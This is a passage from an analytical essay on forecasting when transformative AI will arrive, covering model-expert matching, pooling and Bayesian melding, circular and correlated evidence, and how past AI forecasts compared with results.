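Both sets of numbers come from the same people, so the exercise tests whether their beliefs about prices, spending and algorithms are consistent with their beliefs about AGI. The match is not direct evidence of when TAI will arrive, because a person's beliefs can be consistent and all wrong. For example, a traveller who expects to drive 300 miles at 60 miles an hour and arrive in five hours has consistent beliefs, but will still be late if the road is closed.

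The test is also incomplete, because the institute left Cotra's distribution for the required computation unchanged. The tournament hadn't asked about it, and the model's output is very sensitive to it. The superforecasters' forecasts of prices and spending would be compatible with very early dates if they thought TAI required far less computation, and would put TAI well into the next century if they thought it required far more. The match therefore shows only that their answers are consistent if one also accepts Cotra's distribution and the rest of her model. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters are unlikely to accept these, judging by their comments during the tournament.

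The match also depends on which direct answer one picks. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave TAI a 3.8% chance by 2070, about a ninth of the model's 35%. That survey defined TAI by economic growth, which the model doesn't project. But the closer answer is about Bostrom's opinion, which the model doesn't project either, so the choice of event is no reason to prefer that answer. Moving the model's curve about 40 years later would reconcile it with the 3.8%. That delay could come from a higher computing requirement, or from a belief that TAI would arrive long after the computation became affordable or would never raise growth that much.

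The exercise was more useful for locating disagreement. It showed that, for anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement, different views about prices and spending can move the median by about 40 years. Both sides can debate those prices and spending levels and, in time, measure them.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

When a model and expert judgement still disagree after matching, a forecaster may want to combine them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If the model gives probability p, the experts give q and the model's weight is w, the result is

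wp + (1 − w)q

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives a weighted version of the geometric mean that Adamczewski considered for the survey answers:

odds = (p/(1 − p))ʷ × (q/(1 − q))¹⁻ʷ

For 2070, the superforecasters' figures were 35% from the model and 3.8% from the direct question. Combining them with equal weights gives 19% under linear pooling and 13% under logarithmic pooling. The logarithmic result is lower because that method averages log odds, and odds of 1 to 25 are much further from even than odds of about 1 to 2.

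Epoch AI used linear pooling for the models because it treated them as rival hypotheses. If exactly one model's assumptions are right, the overall probability of TAI is the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that the model is right. But Epoch AI's weights add up to 100%, so they assign no probability to all five models being wrong. For the judgement forecasts it used logarithmic pooling, reasoning that each forecast already takes everything into account and that forecasting practice favours this method.

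The choice of weights affects the models' combined probability of transformative AI by 2050 more than the choice of pooling method does. Applying the team's average weights to the published figures gives 29% with linear pooling and 24% with logarithmic pooling, while individual team members' weights give figures from 16% to 41%. Epoch AI warns that the method affects its combined dates even more than the weights do. This may be true for the latest dates, since some of the models' curves continue for centuries. For the judgement forecasts, both methods give 57% by 2050.

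### Bayesian melding

Pooling changes the combined forecast but not the model's inputs. This can be a problem for someone who expects TAI later than her own inputs imply, because at least one of her beliefs has to change. The statisticians David Poole and Adrian Raftery published a method for this situation, Bayesian melding, in 2000. They applied it to a population model of bowhead whales, where researchers had separate evidence about inputs, such as survival rates, and about the resulting number of whales.

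Suppose a model M turns inputs θ into an output φ, so that φ = M(θ). The forecaster's prior for the inputs, p(θ), implies a prior for the output, p*(φ). She also has a direct prior for the output, q(φ). Melding combines the two output priors by logarithmic pooling:

m(φ) ∝ p*(φ)ʷ q(φ)¹⁻ʷ

It then carries the result back to the inputs by rescaling the probability of each set of inputs according to how much the probability of its output changed:

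m(θ) = p(θ) × m(M(θ)) / p*(M(θ))

Suppose the arrival date depends only on whether the computing requirement is low or high and whether computing grows fast or slowly. A forecaster gives a low requirement a 50% chance and fast growth an 80% chance, and treats the two as independent. Her inputs imply a 40% chance of arrival before 2050, 50% between 2050 and 2100, and 10% later. Asked directly for the probability of each period, she gives 10%, 50% and 40%.

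The table shows how melding changes the inputs. With equal weights, melding multiplies the two probabilities for each period and takes the square root, which gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so dividing each by 0.9 gives final probabilities of 22%, 56% and 22%. Linear pooling would give 25%, 50% and 25%.

| Requirement | Growth | Arrival | Before melding | After melding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
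| Low | Fast | Before 2050 | 40% | 22% |
| Low | Slow | 2050–2100 | 10% | 11% |
| High | Fast | 2050–2100 | 40% | 44% |
| High | Slow | After 2100 | 10% | 22% |

The probability she assigns to a low requirement falls from 50% to 33%, and the probability she assigns to fast growth falls from 80% to 67%. She can then consider whether she believes these new figures. If she has good evidence that growth will be fast, she should give her inputs more weight or reconsider her direct forecast.

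Melding assumes that the model's structure is correct. If the forecaster expects a late date because she doubts that enough computation would produce TAI, melding will wrongly treat that doubt as a higher requirement or slower growth. The superforecasters' 3.8% may well reflect such a doubt. In that case, the model would need another input, such as a delay between affordable computation and economic change. Melding also assumes that the direct forecast contains information that the inputs don't. If the forecaster used the same model to choose her date, melding would count the model twice.

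## When agreement between models and experts is circular

A modeller can make a compute model give almost any date by choosing the threshold, which is the amount of computation TAI is assumed to require. Suppose developers have 10²⁷ units of effective computation in 2025 and the threshold is 10⁴¹. The gap is 14 orders of magnitude, so growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year closes it in 35 years, in 2060. If the threshold is 10⁵⁵ instead, the gap is 28 orders of magnitude, and growth of 0.8 a year also closes it in 2060. Both models match a survey of experts whose median is 2060, even though their thresholds differ by a factor of 100 trillion.

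If the modeller picked her threshold because it gives 2060, the match with the experts supports neither model and shows only that she solved the equation correctly. A tuned threshold and a well-founded one respond differently to new data. If new measurements put growth at 0.8 instead of 0.4, a modeller with real grounds for 10⁴¹ would keep it and move her date to mid-2042, while one who was aiming for 2060 would raise the threshold to 10⁵⁵. If growth stayed at 0.4 but the next survey gave 2047, the second modeller could match it by dividing her original threshold by about 160,000, without having learned anything about computation.

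Few modellers do this so openly. Circular agreement can also arise because a forecaster judges the inputs with a date already in mind, because one model borrows from another, or because the experts read the models' forecasts before giving their own.

### A date taken from an expert

Some modellers openly set a date to match an expert's forecast. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) study how output and wages change as machines take over more work. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs for each one. An "automation index" marks the most complex task machines can do, and it grows exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, the index eventually reaches it and automation is complete.

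That maximum plays the same role as the threshold in a compute model. Korinek and Suh chose it so that full automation takes 20 years in their baseline AGI scenario and five in their aggressive one. They took both figures from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. If the index doubled every six months, as the computation used to train leading AI systems has, the hardest human task in the 20-year scenario would have to be about a trillion times as complex as the hardest task machines can do at the start. In the five-year scenario, it would be about a thousand times as complex. The difference between these multiples comes from Hinton's range, not from an estimate of how complex the hardest task is.

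Citing the 20-year scenario as economic support for Hinton's forecast would count his guess twice. Korinek and Suh don't use it that way. They also simulate a "business-as-usual" scenario, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never reach AGI, and one in which a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks. A scenario can show what would happen to wages if full automation took 20 years without predicting that it will. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and output eventually grows by 18% a year.

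The 18% doesn't depend on Hinton's dates. Long-run growth in the model is

(A − ρ − δ)/η

where A is productivity, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, δ is depreciation and η is risk aversion. Korinek and Suh's values of 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2 give 0.18, and they would give the same figure if full automation took 50 years. The model can therefore inform a debate about growth after AGI, as far as its assumptions hold, but it adds nothing to Hinton's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

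The risk of double counting grows as later papers cite the work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, quotes Hinton's range along with Hinton's caveat that he gave it "without much confidence". To simplify the discussion, Korinek then assumes, in line with Hinton, that AGI will arrive in the foreseeable future. He also cites his paper with Suh as an example of scenario planning. He is open about each step, but a later author who listed Hinton, Korinek and Suh, and Korinek as three sources for AGI within 20 years would be counting Hinton's forecast three times.

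### Inputs judged by the forecaster

A forecaster can also reproduce her own expectations in a model's output without meaning to, because she has to estimate inputs that nobody has measured. Critics raised this objection to the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025.

One of the model's two methods started from METR's time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and extended it until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady exponential growth and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon on that curve becomes infinite after 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so it meets any requirement by then.

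A computational physicist who examined the code pointed out that the 45 months depend on neither the starting horizon nor the requirement. Someone else reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Making up that difference takes about 36 extra doublings, or more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. The simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The early dates therefore depended little on the measured horizon and heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave no uncertainty range for that 10%, and the physicist found their reasons for it weak.

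Another critic concluded that the authors had adjusted the technical details to fit their intuitions. He still gave those intuitions some weight because the authors had good track records on AI, but he thought informed intuition was a different kind of evidence from extrapolating a measured trend.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied that he had tried not to tune the parameters to his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the model's many free parameters were a reason to distrust its forecast. But he argued that METR's measurements gave the forecast empirical support, and that nobody can forecast AGI from simple extrapolation alone.

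The authors also disputed the claim that the model had followed their beliefs and never changed them. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled that the team first set AGI in 2027 because that was his median, which drew partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. The team kept the scenario's 2027 date because rewriting it would have taken a lot of work, but Kokotajlo said they would have done so if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Someone who had helped with the project described the model as a sanity check on the scenario. Kokotajlo thought this was partly right but understated the model's role.

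So the model and its author's views influenced each other. The model helped change his mind, which it could not have done if he had simply tuned it to his own date. But although the model's dates are close to the scenario's, neither independently supports the other, because the same people worked on both for months and revised each in light of the other.

FutureSearch, a separate group of forecasters, provided a more informative comparison by making its own estimates of the parameters. Its median was 2032, while the main forecasters' medians were 2027 and 2028, so changing who judged the inputs moved the date by four or five years. This was still only a partial test, because FutureSearch used the original team's model structure.

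A similar argument arose over biological anchors, in the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). In that post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, claims that Open Philanthropy, which funded Cotra's report, reached its AI dates by invalid reasoning. In the discussion, Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, he didn't admit "that the intuition comes first".

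Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the spreadsheet had changed his intuitions rather than his intuitions shaping the spreadsheet. He granted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuitions still played a central role in his own forecasts. He valued the model because it helped him state and refine those intuitions. Another participant compared the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. Drake's original inputs gave between 1,000 and 100 million civilisations, but that range comes from uncertainty about the inputs and doesn't show that the equation is wrong.

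The comparison is a fair defence of the model's structure but not of any particular date, because the same formula gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses the inputs. The formula is useful for showing what each person must believe about brains, prices and spending to hold their date. This can change someone's mind if an input they are sure of is incompatible with the date they expected. But years later, nobody can reliably work out from memory whether the input or the date came first.

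### Models that reuse other models' inputs

Two models by different people can agree because they share an input. Davidson and Cotra both used biological anchors to estimate how much computation TAI requires, so if the human brain is a poor guide to what AI requires, their dates will be wrong for the same reason. Three of the forecasts Shah and colleagues list depend on that approach. The tournament exercise with Cotra's model also used her estimate of the computation required, so its median of about 2090 is not independent evidence of how much computation TAI needs.

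Some of these influences are hard to trace. Kokotajlo has described the takeoff model behind an abandoned first draft of *AI 2027* as basically a simplified version of Davidson's. He also regards his group's later models as building on Cotra's work, but a critic in the discussion of biological anchors thought they obviously did not. Both could be partly right, since a modeller can adopt an idea without adopting any numbers. The numbers matter most for judging independence. Thomas Kwa took his parameter ranges for METR's simpler model partly from other models, so its median of 2032 is weak confirmation of their dates.

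Modellers have good reasons to share inputs. If someone has already measured how fast computing budgets grow, a second modeller gains little by guessing the rate. Sharing also makes disagreement easier to interpret. Cotra and Davidson use similar requirements, so most of the gap of roughly a decade between their original medians must come from other parts of the models, such as growth rates and the feedback from AI to research. When two models share an input, a difference between their dates can therefore be more informative than a match.

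### Experts who have read the forecasts

Models can also influence experts' forecasts, though the order of publication sometimes rules this out. In 2016, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2061 for HLMI, four years before Cotra's report, so they can't have taken their date from her model. The survey could have influenced her model, because its results were public when she chose the weights for her anchors.

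The direction of influence is harder to establish for later surveys. The *AI 2027* team reported almost a million visitors to its web page within a few weeks, and its members gave talks at OpenAI and Harvard. The scenario can't have affected the earlier survey of December 2024, but it could have affected the Cybernews poll of October 2026. The effect on large surveys may be small, since few respondents to the 2023 survey had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive. Models have much more clearly influenced specialists such as Karnofsky, who drew on biological anchors for his forecast.

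Experts and modellers can also share assumptions without reading each other's dates. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society rely on beliefs about history and technological change as well as technical knowledge. They trace many of these beliefs to writers who predicted a "Singularity". In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that the Singularity's arrival was more certain than how it would happen. Ray Kurzweil later extended the exponential improvement of computer chips to technology as a whole and put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini doubt that the researchers who have since dropped this language have also dropped the assumptions behind it. If they are right, an expert who expects exponential progress may agree with a model that extrapolates it simply because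 both start from the same premise.

They also describe the belief as self-reinforcing, because people who expect AGI compete to build it first. This is different from circular evidence, because a forecast that attracts investment could become correct by bringing the event forward. Compute models already include some of this effect, since Cotra projects spending by assuming that a company expects to succeed in building a transformative model.

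Fisher and Severini make a common influence plausible, but they don't measure it. Their evidence is mainly what prominent writers have argued, and it doesn't show that any expert changed a date after reading a forecast. Researchers could test for this by asking survey respondents which forecasts they have read, or by showing a random half of them a published date before they answer.

Agreement between experts and the public may also be circular. Korinek notes that the short timelines forecast by Hinton and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, are in line with what the general public expects. But Fisher and Severini cite research in which people without technical training rely heavily on cues from prominent figures when they think about AI. If so, the public may have taken its dates from the experts, and its agreement would not be independent support for their forecasts.

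Funding could also make agreement circular. If funders favour researchers who share their dates, published opinion can converge even though nobody changes their mind. Yudkowsky says he believes that Open Philanthropy's AI dates controlled its funding and that it promoted them at the expense of better ones. He invites others to refute this, and the claim needs independent evidence before anyone relies on it.

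An expert who studies a good published model and changes her date is better informed than before, and her new date may well be the best one to use. But it is a mistake to count that date as independent confirmation of the model that led her to it.

### How many independent sources there are

Averaging two estimates reduces error less when one depends on the other. Suppose each has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of 20/√2, or about 14.1 years. If one estimate copies the other, the average still has a typical error of 20 years.

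Most real cases fall between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally precise and the errors of every pair have the correlation ρ, the equivalent number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. If each source has a typical error of 20 years, averaging all five reduces it only to about 18.

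| Number of sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If sources' errors have a correlation of ρ, the sources are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. AI Impacts combined 1,714 sets of answers to get the date for HLMI in its 2023 survey. If the respondents' errors had a correlation of only 0.2, those answers would be worth about five independent ones. Surveying more people would measure average opinion more precisely, but it would not remove an error that the whole field shares. The five dates that Growiec and Prettner list as signs of a consensus would be worth fewer than two independent forecasts if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

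When two models share only one input, averaging them reduces the error, but by less than if they shared none. Suppose the requirement contributes an error of 16 years to each model and the growth rate contributes 12, for a total of √(16² + 12²) = 20 years. If the models share the requirement but estimate growth separately, averaging them reduces only the growth error, from 12 years to 8.5. The total falls to about 18 years, compared with 14.1 if the models shared nothing.

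Experts can be strongly correlated even if they never speak to each other. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, treat each opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence plus random error. If two experts give the same weights to the same evidence, their opinions have the correlation

1/(1 + δ)

where δ is the variance of the random error divided by the variance of the opinions without it. A δ of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the pieces of evidence is especially important, because it lets experts agree even when they look at different things. For example, AI companies' revenue, computing budgets and test scores have all risen together. Someone who extrapolates revenue and someone who extrapolates test scores are therefore less independent than their methods suggest.

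Broomell and Budescu also cite earlier studies from other fields, which found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures make 0.8 a reasonable value to try, but they don't establish the right one for AI dates. The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, and their answers can also be correlated because everyone is tracking the truth. Nobody can calculate the correlation between errors until TAI arrives, so an analyst has to try several values.

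A very close match can be a warning sign. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of 20 years, the typical difference between them is about 28 years. They would fall within five years of each other only about 14% of the time, even if both methods were sound. When several uncertain forecasts cluster more tightly than their stated errors allow, either the forecasters have overstated their uncertainty or the forecasts are not independent.

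Agreement among experts is also a poor guide to accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert judgements on questions whose answers later became known and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, recommends either training experts to make their opinions more independent or combining their opinions with a method that allows for the dependence. Adding more experts with the same training and reading helps much less.

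### Whether the same data can calibrate and confirm

Many climate scientists think that evidence used to set a model's parameters can never support the model. They don't know exactly how strongly aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet, so they choose the value that best fits past temperatures. Testing the model against those same temperatures then seems circular.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that the same data can properly do both jobs. In Bayesian terms, a model with adjustable parameters is a family of specific versions. The probability of the evidence E under the family M is an average over its versions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

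P(E | M) = Σ P(E | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ | M)

Suppose a researcher has measured several time horizons and wants to compare steady growth with accelerating growth. Each kind of growth has two versions that she considered equally plausible. The invented figures below give the probability of her measurements under each version.

| Family | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 30% | 10% | 20% |
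| Accelerating growth | 6% | 2% | 4% |

Within the steady family, the data favour version 1 by 3 to 1, which is calibration. They also favour the steady family over the accelerating one by 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is confirmation. She has used the data only once, to compare all four versions.

A climate study by Harvey and Kaufmann did much the same. They compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. Every version that fitted the temperature record about as well as the best one belonged to the first group. The same comparison halved the likely range for the effect of aerosols. Steele and Werndl conclude that Harvey and Kaufmann legitimately used the record both to calibrate the models and to favour one group over the other.

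This argument is less useful to someone who fits a model to an expert date. Both models at the start of this section give exactly 2060, so an expert date of 2060 favours neither. Suppose instead that one family of models gives equal probability to every year from 2030 to 2129, while a stricter family gives equal probability only to the years from 2050 to 2069. If 2060 were the true arrival date, its probability would be 1% under the first family and 5% under the second. It would therefore favour the stricter family by 5 to 1, even if both modellers then used it to set their thresholds.

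A survey median is an opinion about the arrival date, not an observation of it. If the experts would have given 2060 whichever model was right, their date is equally probable under both models and isn't evidence for either. Steele and Werndl treat relevance as a separate question from double counting, since irrelevant data should not be used even once. A temperature record is at least a measurement of the climate, but an expert's date is relevant only if the expert can tell, to some degree, when the event will happen.

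Steele and Werndl also identify counting old evidence again as a real error. They imagine a detective who finds an earring and strands of hair at a murder scene and announces that the rich lady visiting the manor is the most plausible suspect. He can't then cite the earring and the hair as further evidence against her, because they are why he suspected her.

A modeller may count the same evidence twice if she already knew that surveys gave 2060 when she decided which thresholds were plausible. Suppose she had considered her model and a rival equally likely, and the surveys justify odds of 5 to 1 for hers. Her probability for her model should then be 83%. If she counts the surveys again when she compares her result with them, the odds become 25 to 1 and her probability rises to 96%. To find out what the surveys add, she would have to work out what she would have believed without them, which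 is very hard for anyone who has followed the subject for years.

Other theories of evidence are stricter. The philosopher John Worrall holds that data used to construct a specific version of a theory support that version but not the general theory behind it. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), Steele and Werndl themselves find that some methods, in particular cross-validation, uphold part of the case for separate data. In cross-validation, a researcher fits the model to part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts left out. *Model-Selection Theory* concludes that the simple ban on double counting needs revising, but that how to revise it depends on which theory of confirmation one accepts. Modellers of TAI can use cross-validation on past trends in computing or test scores, but not on arrival dates, because there are no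 observed dates to test against.

### Checks for independence

The simplest check is for modellers to disclose every date that influenced their model, so that readers can avoid counting the same judgement twice. Korinek and Suh do this when they explain that their two scenarios span Hinton's range. A modeller who did not aim for any date can still list the forecasts she knew when she chose her inputs, and say which numbers she took from other models.

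A modeller can also refit the model without any expert dates. Suppose that, without the survey, she could say only that the threshold lies between 10³⁰ and 10⁵⁰. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the crossing date would fall anywhere from 2032 to 2082. That range includes 2060 but gives no particular reason to expect it, so all of the original model's apparent precision would have come from the experts. This check works better if someone who doesn't know the original result chooses the inputs. If the date is too well known for that, the modeller can at least commit to her inputs before she runs the model.

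Varying the inputs set by judgment shows which of them determine the date. Changing an input that ought to matter can also reveal a problem with the model. Setting the starting horizon in the *AI 2027* model to an absurd 15 nanoseconds barely changed the most likely date, which exposed such a problem. Modellers should also vary the shape of the curve, since a range of values for the wrong curve can miss most of the uncertainty.

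A forecaster can see what a model changed in her forecast by writing down her full distribution over arrival dates before building the model and again after seeing its result. If her median moves from 2060 to 2045, something in the exercise changed her mind, and she can trace which input did it. An unchanged median is harder to interpret, because the model may have confirmed her view or merely reproduced it. Such a record would have helped settle the argument over whether Kokotajlo's intuitions or his settings for biological anchors came first.

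Finally, a modeller can test her model by predicting something she did not use to fit it. The two models that give 2060 differ on how much effective computation developers will have in 2035. Growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year gives 10³¹ units, and growth of 0.8 gives 10³⁵. Measurements over the next few years could rule out at least one model, which the survey date could not do. A successful prediction would support the growth rate but not the threshold, which the modeller could still have copied from the experts. To test the threshold before TAI arrives, she would have to use the same method to predict how much computation a lesser ability requires, and publish the prediction before any system has that ability.

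## How forecasts have fared against results

Predictions whose dates have passed are the most independent evidence about whose forecasts to trust, because experts and modellers can base their dates on each other's but can't change how well an AI system did on a past test. Even this evidence isn't entirely independent. Developers can tune a system to a well-known test, and people disagree about whether a system has met a loosely worded milestone.

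Past results test a date like 2098 only indirectly. A 2015 study cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that superforecasters predict events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predict events 60 days away. The year 2098 is almost 90 times as far off as 300 days. A forecaster who correctly predicts test scores can also be wrong about what those scores lead to.

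A good forecasting record on other subjects may not carry over to AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Metaculus forecasts about AI beat Laplace's rule of succession by a smaller margin than Metaculus forecasts in general did. Only 56 of the 1,373 questions in that comparison were about AI, and they may have been harder than the rest.

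Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made short-range and long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between their short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The comparison covered beliefs about existential risk, not arrival dates, but it is a reason not to assume that the best short-range forecasters have the best view of 2100.

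### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. In 2023 Alexander compared the median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that the researchers had dated too early and six too late. They had dated the history essay to 2023, the year he counted it as met. He found only one result outside their stated 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* by then, and it had not.

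This even balance depends on some doubtful grading. Alexander counts human-level speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as met when he grades the 2016 survey, but as unmet for the 2022 one. If he had treated both as unmet throughout, only four milestones would have come sooner than the researchers expected.

The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same questions. By Alexander's count, AI had met nine of the milestones by 2023, all before the median date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. AI had already met some of the milestones when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the median date for playing that well was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do.

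That excuse doesn't apply to the five milestones that judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. A stricter judge might have disagreed here too. One of the five was explaining why an AI chose its moves in a computer game, and a chatbot can explain a move fluently without giving the real reason for it.

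Alexander suggests that people give whatever waiting time sounds right for a task of a given difficulty, regardless of the year. The median milestone date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, about half the shift that a constant waiting time would produce. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that "five to ten years" turned out to be correct for tasks of medium difficulty. His explanation fits the milestones better than it fits HLMI, whose date hardly moved.

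The most striking miss may be in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. The 2023 survey's date for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, or a similar problem, was about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 volunteers certified a proof of it that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude, as Linford (2026) reports in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

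Whether this meets the milestone depends on how much Alpöge contributed, since a strict grader would require the machine to have worked without him. If it counts, it came about 24 years early and before HLMI, which the same survey expected first. Someone who wants to move late dates earlier can cite the 24 years, but the order shows that AI can get far in one of the hardest intellectual fields while people still do most of the world's work.

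### Tournament and panel forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of them were about AI test results: competition problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

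| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to little more than one observation. A single row favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is a modest reason to prefer their view of AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

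The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so these errors don't come from a general pessimism about technology. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that the group medians beat it either. This offers some support for models that extrapolate trends, though only over two or three years. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that many of the questions suited the rule because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

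In an earlier experiment, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in this experiment too. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since repeated the mistake. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI system's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a changing set of very difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

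A reader commenting on the results pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four leading models had each solved one before, and together they had solved three different problems. The reader therefore thought the advance was smaller than the scores suggest. The score may also partly reflect luck. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the record is the best score among several models, which makes a lucky result more likely.

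METR's time horizon gives a more reliable comparison. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest horizon at 80% reliability that any AI system would reach by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

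Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, the figure would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have expected growth to slow to the earlier trend. One new model accounted for most of the growth they had forecast for the whole year, although a forecast made in the spring could still prove right if later models were not much better.

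### Forecasts of spending and computing

Underestimates of computing matter more for late dates, because modellers use such figures directly as inputs. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but according to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimates put the cost above that by 2023. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the actual cost at that point, and she had become less confident in it in 2022.

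The superforecasters were also too pessimistic about the price of computing. Within a year, Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing a dollar buys fell outside their 90% range. Some had used old data and so predicted future prices higher than those already available. They also seem to have underestimated how fast algorithms improve. They expected the computing needed for a given level of performance to halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI's historical estimate is nine months.

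These forecasts gave a median of about 2090 in Cotra's model, and correcting the starting cost alone wouldn't move that date much. At the superforecasters' own growth rates, effective computation increases by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error at the start shifts the date by only three or four years. Their assumption that spending would double every 8.4 years matters far more. Hadshar cites an analysis that found the cost of the largest runs had been doubling about every six months. If spending doubled even once a year, effective computation would grow nearly twice as fast and reach any given threshold in just over half the time, unless developers ran short of money first. The 2090 median therefore depends on a slowdown in spending that had not begun when the forecasters predicted it.

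Metaculus users also guessed too low on one part of the question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*. Their median forecast for the largest training run was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days and their upper quartile was 37,300, but the result was 321,000, about 19 times the median.

### Fast forecasts

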